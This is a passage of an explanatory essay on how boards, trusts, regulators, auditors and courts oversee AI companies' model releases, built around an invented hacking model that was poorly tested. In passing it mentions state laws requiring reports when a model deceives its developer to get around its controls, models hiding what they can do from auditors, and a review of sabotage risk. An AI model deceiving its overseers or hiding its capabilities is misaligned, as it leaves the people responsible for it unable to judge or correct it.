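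Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Two percent of that is $40 billion, so the lower threshold of $2 million applies. A $2 million stake is one-millionth of the company, or roughly 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. Stockholders can combine their holdings, so 200 people with $10,000 each could sue together.

The $2 million option applies only to companies with listed shares. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, judging by the value of its foundation's stake, so shareholders would have needed about $10 billion of stock between them to sue. Listing Anthropic's shares therefore made it much easier to sue its directors over the balancing duty, though not much easier to win.

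Stockholders must hold the required stake on the day they sue. If they sue on the company's behalf, they generally must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so someone can't buy stock after a dangerous launch and then challenge it. These minimum stakes don't apply to an ordinary oversight claim, which a person with a single share can bring.

The hospital patients in the invented case couldn't bring either claim. Directors must weigh the patients' interests, but under the Delaware Code this requirement doesn't create a duty to the patients. The patients might be able to sue the company for their injuries under other laws. To challenge the directors' balancing, they would have to find stockholders willing to sue, who might care more about the lost customers than about the hospitals.

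Anthropic's trust apparently couldn't bring a balancing claim by itself, because its single share is far below 2% of the stock and has no obvious market value. The trustees would have to remove directors or find other stockholders willing to sue. The OpenAI Foundation has a large enough stake to sue OpenAI's directors.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is different because it belongs to the foundation. The company's stockholders probably couldn't sue the committee's members for decisions they made in that role. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene if they thought the foundation's directors had betrayed its charitable purpose.

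### Getting the board's papers

Strine's ruling shows why stockholders need a company's records before they sue. Blue Bell's minutes were strong evidence because they contained so little about food safety. Delaware law lets stockholders request such records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. Stockholders can still get the minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials that directors received in connection with action they took. They must describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. Before then, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when formal records weren't enough. Now a stockholder who wants a particular additional record generally has to show a compelling need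 for it and provide clear evidence that it is essential, although a court can order the company to produce substitutes if it didn't keep proper minutes.

Suppose a tester had written to her manager that the hacking model got only one attempt at each network. If that message never reached the board, stockholders would probably never see it. They might get the summary the directors read, but it could leave out the problem. The narrower right makes it harder for stockholders to obtain anything that stays with management, so it is now more important that directors receive the original test reports.

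Stockholders may find it hard to get even a report that reaches the board. Anthropic's directors often don't have to vote on a Risk Report, so the company could argue that the directors took no action and that stockholders' right to inspect records doesn't cover the report. It's unclear whether a court would agree.

OpenAI's stockholders can ask for the company's records, but the committee's minutes belong to the foundation, which has no stockholders. They might therefore learn what the company's board read about a model but not why the committee allowed its release.

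The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the first Boeing case that boards should document their safety work in records they can later show to stockholders. That advice gives directors a reason to discuss test results properly, but it may also encourage them to write cautious minutes that record a "thorough discussion" and leave out the doubts.

### What trustees owe

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust aren't directors, so the duty of oversight doesn't apply to them. They have to follow the trust agreement and use their powers for the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, that purpose covers the people Anthropic affects as well as its profit and mission. Delaware lets a trust agreement reduce trustees' duties and liability, but the agreement can't excuse wilful misconduct.

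Suppose a Risk Report shows that executives released the hacking model without the filter, and the trustees re-elect every director without asking a question. This might be a poor use of their powers, but a court would probably hesitate to call it misconduct. The trustees would be at even less legal risk if they took the threat seriously and decided that the directors had learned from what happened.

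It's also hard to see who would sue the trustees. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic and some long-term stockholders could, but the company's executives approved the release and the stockholders profited from it. They would have more reason to sue trustees who replaced directors to slow the company down. A state attorney general can enforce a charitable trust on the public's behalf, but may not be able to enforce this one because it also protects a business's profits. The trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 may have changed who can sue.

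### Freedom or lack of control

Supporters of public benefit status think it frees boards to put safety first. In an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what he would do with the company.

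The same freedom could matter a great deal at an AI company. If a careless competitor offered to buy Anthropic for twice its value, the directors could refuse because they expected the buyer to remove the models' safeguards. After the MPower ruling, stockholders would find it hard to challenge that decision. The freedom matters less for a decision to delay a model for a month, which directors of an ordinary company could probably make too.

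Critics answer that the law lets directors choose safety but rarely requires them to. Boston 25 News reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology policy at Cornell, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit gets expensive. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced their work is good for humanity that they don't ask the right questions.

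The Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. But the board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them. For example, the board could count how many Risk Reports the company published on time, and report complete success in a year when the company released a dangerous model. The company doesn't need an outsider to check the report unless its charter or bylaws require one.

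The critics are right that stockholders would struggle to win a lawsuit against a board that had read and discussed the test results and released the model anyway. The supporters have a better case when the directors already want to be careful, because the law removes one of the main reasons they might give for releasing the model. An executive can still argue that a delay would be a mistake, but can't truthfully tell the board that its duty to stockholders requires the release.

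## How does oversight from inside differ from accountability to outsiders?

Directors can see a dangerous test result before anyone outside the company does, and they can stop the release. Regulators, courts and auditors usually see less and act later, but executives can't remove a regulator or a judge, or cut their powers at a board meeting. Company law mostly leaves it to stockholders to challenge directors, and those challenges seldom succeed. Newer laws in Europe and three American states give governments and the public a right to some of the test results.

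### Six kinds of overseer

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who can change its powers | What it can demand | What it can impose | Who learns the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board or board committee | Stockholders, or a trust or foundation with that right | The board, for a committee; the board and stockholders, for the charter | Almost any company record | A delay, a new policy or a new chief executive | Usually only the company |
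| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees | Stockholders, by a large enough vote | Company information, with some exceptions | Replacement of directors it elects | Usually only the trust and the company |
| Regulator | Elected officials | Lawmakers | Whatever the law lists | Fines, often through a court | Often only the regulator, unless it takes action |
| Court | Elected officials or voters | Lawmakers | Documents and sworn testimony that bear on a case | Damages, penalties and orders | Usually the public |
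| Paid auditor | The company | The company, unless a law sets the terms | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Nothing beyond a bad report | The company, and the public if a law requires it |
| Outside evaluator | Its own organisation, but the company grants access | The company, by limiting access | Usually nothing | Nothing beyond bad publicity | The public, if the evaluator is free to publish |

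Paid auditors come from outside but depend on the company for their fees, and a company that dislikes a report can hire another firm next year. Evaluators such as METR often depend on the company for access to its models. Neither can force the company to act, so their findings matter only if a board, a regulator or the public acts on them.

Companies can influence regulators too, by lobbying for weaker laws. The maximum penalty in California's AI safety bill fell from $10 million to $1 million during the legislative process, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York cut its penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But lawmakers have to vote on such changes in public, whereas Anthropic's board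 can rewrite the company's safety policy in private after consulting the trust.

Courts can get better evidence than most overseers because witnesses testify under oath, but courts are slow. Former OpenAI employees and directors testified in 2026 about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, more than three years after the test took place.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show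 compliance another way.

A company that follows the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it launches a model in Europe. The report contains the test results and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and take up to 15 more working days to finish the full report. Companies must normally have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. The public gets a summary only if publishing one would help assess or reduce the risk.

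The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can appoint experts to test it. In the invented case, those experts could rerun the hacking test with ten attempts at each network. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing its requests. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

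The Code is unusually specific about boards. To comply, a large company can assign oversight of "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models) to an independent council or to a committee of its supervising board, such as a risk or audit committee. A senior executive who doesn't run the business creating the risk should monitor how the company handles it, and internal or external auditors should tell the supervising body whether the process works. All these people need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

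OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. The parent company presumably chooses that subsidiary's directors, and it's unclear whether those directors could hold back a model that executives in California wanted to release. OpenAI also promises to write and carry out a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code that its yearly assessment finds.

### California, New York and Illinois

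Three American states have passed very similar laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, takes effect in stages, also starting in January 2027. The strictest duties apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only very large training runs reach.

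| Law | Must companies report test results? | To whom? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in a Model Report if they follow the Code | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Yes, in summary | The public; a state office for models used internally | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, in summary | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
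| Illinois | Yes, in summary | The public; a state agency for models used internally | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, shows how little the state receives. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it launches a model. Normally every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that its own staff use. The public can't obtain these internal-use summaries through a records request. These provisions don't let the office approve or refuse a release, nor do they entitle it to the testers' logs.

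The state penalties are small for companies of this size. If delaying the hypothetical hacking model by a month would cost $200 million in sales, a $1 million fine would be 0.5% of that loss. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and private citizens can't sue the company under the law. An investigation and its publicity would probably worry executives more than the fine.

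The 26 break-ins might not fall under these laws. The laws cover risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For hacking, they apply only if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's or user's control. The invented model broke into the practice networks by itself, which suggests that it could attack without such oversight. But a company that expected criminals to direct the model step by step could argue that the state laws didn't require it to report the risk.

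Companies must also report "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which apparently injured nobody, would probably be reportable only if it fit that last description.

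New York's law could become stricter without another vote. It lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department may also pass incident reports to the attorney general, and from 2028 it will publish a yearly report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A later State Senate bill would require outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks.

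### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a step beyond relying on developers' self-reporting.

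The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version lawmakers passed between the two chambers, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted copies of what the company published and anything else reasonably necessary, though the company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

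Auditors check whether the company obeyed the law, which includes following its own safety framework, but not whether a release was wise. If the company promised in its framework to make ten attempts at each practice network and its testers made only one, the auditor should report the difference. If the framework didn't specify a number, the company could pass its audit with the same poor test.

Good auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the companies. Developers choose their own auditors and have until 2028 to find a suitable one.

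The audit could still help directors. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, which Latham & Watkins suggests could include board or committee oversight of catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore ask what the safety committee received about the hacking model and what its members did next. Directors would then have a reason to ask about the model themselves, since a partly public report could show that they hadn't.

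### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can tell outsiders what a company leaves out of its summaries. In California and Illinois, a developer can't punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the AI safety law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. In Illinois, they can also report to the emergency management agency. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to prove it.

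The protection covers staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester who knew that the hacking model had only one attempt at each network would probably qualify, but an engineer in the sales department wouldn't. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protection. Even the tester might not be protected if she thought the test was sloppy but couldn't point to a serious danger or a broken law.

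These provisions don't protect disclosures to journalists or private safety organisations. They therefore probably wouldn't cover the kind of disclosure that OpenAI alleged when it fired three safety researchers, even if that disclosure revealed a real danger. More general whistleblower laws might cover it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers, so New York relies on its general labour law, which protects employees who tell a public body about lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public health. In Europe, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act has applied since August 2026.

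The whistleblower rules also require companies to inform the board. Under the Illinois law, a large developer must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. A complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the directors without going to him. California has a similar rule, which fills the gap in Anthropic's own policy on complaints about its chief executive.

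### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 combines inside and outside oversight but makes neither compulsory. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to set up the board committee and to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release. Each also promises to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works.

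A committee that hears directly from the auditor depends less on executives, which addresses one of the biggest weaknesses of boards. But the auditor only has to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". In the invented case, the auditor could confirm that the company's alarms worked and its filter was on without judging whether 26 break-ins were too many.

Under the safety accord, the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard notes. A company can choose its own auditor and agree on how much that auditor will see. The text quoted in The Western Journal doesn't promise to publish the findings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called the accord morally binding, but the accord adds no new regulatory requirements.

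The accord might lead to stronger requirements, since the companies accepted in it that turning these steps into law "may make sense." A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If Congress required the audits, companies would have to hire an auditor even when the result might delay a launch.

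An earlier federal scheme lets officials examine a model before customers get it, which state regulators cannot do. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month of access before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month should be long enough to repeat the hacking test, but companies can decline to take part.

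The government kept the rules for this review private, Nolan reported in August (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). The following month, a group of advocates objected and urged the White House to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a list of the networks a model can break into would help criminals. Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend, because outsiders need them to judge whether officials ask for the right tests and treat companies equally.

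### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another mix of inside and outside oversight in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

An evaluator who works alongside the testers could notice during testing that a model being tested for hacking gets only one attempt at each network. A regulator who reads the summary at launch might never find out. The evaluator could also see models that only staff use, which the public learns very little about.

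American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them for asking unwelcome questions. An AI company that voluntarily invites evaluators can usually end the invitation. Evaluators would be more independent if they could publish their conclusions or take them straight to the board, and if someone other than the company paid them. Otherwise, they might find the same problems as employees and have just as much trouble getting anyone to act.

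California lawmakers have considered a registry to make AI auditors more accountable. Under Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to it. A company looking for a lenient auditor might then find that others had already complained about the one it wanted. But a registry wouldn't require companies to be audited, and California's law on advanced models doesn't either.

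### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The investigation doesn't mean that any of the companies broke the law.

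Unlike the accord, an FTC investigation doesn't depend on the companies' consent. The agency can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. Suppose a company had told customers that it tested its hacking model thoroughly. Investigators could ask for the testers' messages, including one saying they had tried each network only once, even if that message had never reached the board.

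The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act against a company whose claims about its safety tests don't match what it did. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It seeks an order to stop, and can then ask for penalties if the company breaks the order. It also has no general power to license AI models, so a company could openly say that its model was dangerous and still sell it.

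Investigations like this are usually confidential and can take years, so they are better at discouraging companies from misleading people about the next model than at stopping the current one.

### Early access or independence

A strong argument for inside oversight is that directors can read the test results before a model is released and ask for another test. Once a company lets people download a model, a fine can't bring back the copies. Even if the model stays on the company's computers, criminals may do their damage in the first week. Directors can also consider evidence that would be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and they don't have to prove that anyone broke a law.

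A director can also respond to a danger that lawmakers didn't foresee. If the hacking model turned out to be exceptionally good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords, the committee could hold back its release that afternoon. A regulator might first have to work out whether the law covered the problem.

The argument for outsiders is that the people who most need checking have too much influence over the insiders. Executives supply most of a board's information, and a chief executive like Meta's can decide who sits on the board. Even directors with no conflict of interest control only their own company. If they delay a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one, the company may lose customers without making anybody safer. A regulator can apply the same rule to both companies.

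In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic similarly writes that the best way to put its safety recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic may well benefit from rules that bind its competitors, but it makes a good point about competition.

Companies need both inside oversight and accountability to outsiders. A regulator that learns about a model on launch day relies on someone inside the company having asked the right questions earlier, and a director who asked them may need the regulator's backing to win a board vote.

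### When a company's policy becomes enforceable

California's law gives that director some backing by making it illegal for the company to breach its published safety framework. If the framework bars the company from releasing the hacking model until a filter for attack requests is ready, the director can tell the board that an earlier release would break the law.

Outsiders can also strengthen the committee itself, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did when they attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. In turn, the minutes and test reports that a careful committee asked for could later give investigators evidence they would otherwise lack.

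But a company that might be penalized for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Executives who don't want to wait for the filter could ask the board to remove the requirement first, which would at least force them to explain the change publicly.

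Companies also have some choice about which policy the law applies to. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, not its better-known Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise handles California's requirements in separate documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. That policy contains Anthropic's promise to get the trust's approval for certain Risk Reports, so breaking the promise might not by itself break the law.

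California prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, even when the policies they describe are voluntary. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If Anthropic claimed that its trustees had approved a report they had never seen, the attorney general could have a case, even though the company had only voluntarily promised to get their approval.

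## What would make a board or trust better at judging test results?

Directors and trustees struggle to judge test results because managers choose most of what they read and few of them could recognise a weak test. The most promising proposals would give boards and trusts their own experts and require a vote before each release. The evidence for these proposals is thin and comes mainly from other industries. Banks with powerful, experienced risk overseers did better in the 2008 financial crisis, but banks that set up a risk committee because a law required it did not become safer.

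### Auditors who report to the board

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should copy a practice common in other industries, in which a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. In the invented case, the risk officer might report that the hacking model had broken into 18 of 40 practice networks. The auditor would add that the testers had allowed only one attempt at each network, so the score was probably too low.

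Schuett suggests that auditors could attend the meetings where staff choose tests and argue about the results, so the auditors might notice a dangerous ability that nobody planned to test for. They could also take complaints from employees who don't trust their managers. Catching a model that hides what it can do would take much more technical skill.

The main drawback of using internal auditors is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that would have taken weeks or months more to fix. Executives can also win auditors over informally, and few people know both auditing and AI. Microsoft and Alphabet already had internal auditors in 2022, but *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* warns that such teams at big technology companies often neglect AI's risks to society.

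*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal auditors would do. They could check the tests of the model itself. This is the most direct approach, but it is also the most expensive, and the findings go out of date quickly. Checking how the company makes decisions is cheaper, but a company with good procedures can still have bad safeguards. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk policies in writing in 2017, when hackers got in through a known flaw that its staff hadn't fixed.

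Gomez and colleagues favour a head of internal audit who works for the company and brings in outside specialists. The employee can handle the most secret material, while the specialists add skills and credibility. An auditor who used to be a tester shouldn't check tests they recently designed.

Auditors work slowly compared with AI developers. Most companies audit even their riskiest activities only about once a year, and a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so a rapid review would take up two-fifths to half of the time between releases. It would probably work better to audit the whole testing process once a year and check only the test plan for each new model.

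### Three lines of defence

Internal audit is part of a system called the three lines of defence. Managers and researchers handle the risks of what they build, risk and compliance staff help and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The system is meant to stop a risk from going unwatched when two teams each think the other is handling it. With the hacking model, the risk staff would question the score of 18, and the auditors would check that they had done so.

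In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew of the system said their organisation used it. A 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found that 96% of financial institutions used it.

Yet *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* found no good study of whether the system reduces risk. The nearest evidence, which covers only internal audit, is a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It compared parts of the same company that auditors had and hadn't examined. Managers in the audited parts perceived a greater fall in risk. The sample was small, and managers might feel safer after an audit even if the risk hadn't changed.

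Critics argue that companies reward managers for profits more than for caution, and that risk staff are often too close to managers or lack the skill to challenge them. Each group may also relax because it expects the others to catch mistakes. Schuett replies that the results depend on how a company sets up the system. That is fair, but it makes the system hard to evaluate, because supporters can blame any failure on a poor set-up.

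### Lessons from ethics boards

A company could also create a separate ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* divides the task into five choices: what the board is responsible for, whether it sits inside or outside the company, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has.

Two failures show why these choices matter. Google closed its outside AI council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should choose the first members, and that a company shouldn't be able to remove a member over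 the substance of a decision.

Voting rules can determine whether a board's objectors are able to stop a release. If a ten-member board needs seven votes to act, four objectors can stop a release that requires the board's approval, but it takes seven to stop one that goes ahead by default. The board also needs to be able to call its own urgent meetings, or the company could launch a model before the members could vote.

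Even Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe ethics boards as an extra layer that mostly supports or duplicates other work. They warn that staff might test less carefully if they expected the board to catch problems. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore probably gain more by applying these lessons to the trust and committees they already have than by creating a new ethics board.

### Staff, money and evaluators

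Part-time trustees can't read thousands of pages of test logs, but two or three staff who have run such tests could read the important parts for them. The trust or committee would hire and dismiss these staff.

Budgets for existing boards vary widely. Axon paid members of its former board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, with only two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board has about $20 million a year, and Meta pays for several years in advance, which makes it harder to use the next budget as a threat. For Anthropic, $20 million would be one hundred-thousandth of the company's value when it listed.

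Finding the right people would be harder than finding the money. AI companies compete for experienced testers, and a tester who hopes to work for Anthropic later may be reluctant to annoy it. *How to design an AI ethics board* also questions whether a board should pay for outside experts when the company could hire the same ones. The board might spend a lot to repeat work that somebody had already done.

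One option is for the board or trust to hire the evaluators, because experts behave differently depending on who hires them. Since 2002, American law has made a listed company's audit committee, not its managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside accountants. A safety committee could have the same responsibility for evaluators, who would send it their report without showing managers a draft. Executives could still correct factual errors in a separate note that the committee would also see.

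An evaluator who reports directly to the committee could still have to rely on the company's answers. When METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and mostly didn't inspect the sensitive evidence itself, according to Gomez and colleagues. The evaluator's contract should therefore list the logs and models the evaluator can use, and require the evaluator to tell the committee about any refusal of access.

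Wider access also creates a security risk, because test results can include attack methods that work. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting only a few people see the most sensitive material, or having outsiders read it in a secure room for a limited time. Both options make the review less thorough, but they are better than giving the evaluator only a summary.

### Written arguments for safety

A safety case gives directors an argument to question instead of just a test score. Staff might claim that the hacking model won't lead to a serious attack because a filter blocks most requests for attack code, account checks keep out known criminals, and monitors catch the rest. They would give the evidence for each step and say what would prove it wrong. A director could then ask what happens if the filter fails.

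Google DeepMind already writes safety cases for models that reach a capability threshold, and Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose. A board or trust could judge test results better if its voting members received the safety argument, with the scores attached, before they decided.

Writing a safety case takes a lot of staff time, and the result can be persuasive without being true. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake, since the people writing its safety case usually expect the model to be released. The committee should also get a written case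 against release from somebody who didn't work on the model.

### Recorded votes and published decisions

At Anthropic and OpenAI, a release normally goes ahead unless a director or committee intervenes. Under a recorded-vote rule, a company could not release a major model until the responsible committee had approved it and recorded each member's vote. If the members couldn't agree or couldn't meet, the company would have to delay the release.

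At one major release every 110 days, the rule would require three or four votes a year, which is manageable. But companies probably release models more often now, and they make many small updates. The rule would need an exception for those updates, which would give executives a reason to describe a new model as a small update. The committee's technical staff should therefore decide which releases count as major.

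A committee that has to approve everything could start approving releases without scrutiny, and executives might feel less responsible once the directors had signed off. The chief executive should therefore have to approve the release before the committee does, and sign the safety case. A committee vote would at least show that the members had considered the model.

Outsiders would learn this only if the committee published its votes. The Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates, names who voted for and against each decision the same day. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired those meetings for eight years. A safety committee could likewise publish its vote and any conditions at launch, then its reasons within a month, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

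If members knew the public would read their doubts, they might be less frank or settle disagreements privately before the meeting. This is a good reason to delay publishing full transcripts, but a weaker reason to hide the vote. Existing ethics boards don't offer much of a model. Axon's board published two annual reports, and Meta's Oversight Board keeps its minutes private.

### What happened at banks

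Banks offer better evidence than most industries because many of them have had risk committees and risk officers for years. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which together held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system in 2007. They scored each group every year on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
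- whether that officer was a senior executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people there
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli compared these scores with how far each group's shares fell on its worst 5% of trading days, when the average loss was 4.7%. For a bank one standard deviation higher on the index, clearly stronger than average, the loss was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on the method. That would reduce a 4.7% loss to between about 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks with strong scores before the crisis also had about 11% smaller losses on their worst days in 2007 and 2008, and fewer of their loans went bad.

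These differences are modest, and the scores may not have caused them. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this with several statistical methods and concluded that a change in the bank's attitude to risk couldn't explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart. They also found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards. A serious incident therefore may not be enough to make an AI company improve its oversight.

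A later study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, is better at isolating cause and effect. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The study compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above the $10 billion line with similar banks just below it.

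*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary by the researchers, reports no evidence that the committees or officers required by Dodd-Frank reduced risk at banks. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose in 14% and showed no significant change in 83%. Some banks may have treated the requirement as a nuisance or appointed unqualified people. Others may have taken more risks because they felt safer with a committee watching.

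Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* reports that banks almost doubled their use of the word "risk" between 2005 and 2015, but that the new requirements didn't explain the increase.

The two studies can both be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful and experienced the overseers were, while the Dodd-Frank study measured what happened when banks had to appoint overseers. Perhaps oversight works only when the overseers have power and experience. Or perhaps careful banks choose strong oversight and would have been safer than other banks even without it. In either case, a new committee by itself is weak evidence of safety, including the committees that companies are now creating under the White House accord.

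The results only partly apply to AI companies. Researchers can use thousands of days of share prices to measure the risk to a bank's shareholders, but share prices wouldn't measure the danger a model poses to the public. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a similar study of them would be nearly impossible. Banks also have well-tested ways to measure many of their risks. AI tests are newer and less reliable, so independent checks may be more useful at an AI company, but they are harder to do well.

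### One release, from test plan to vote

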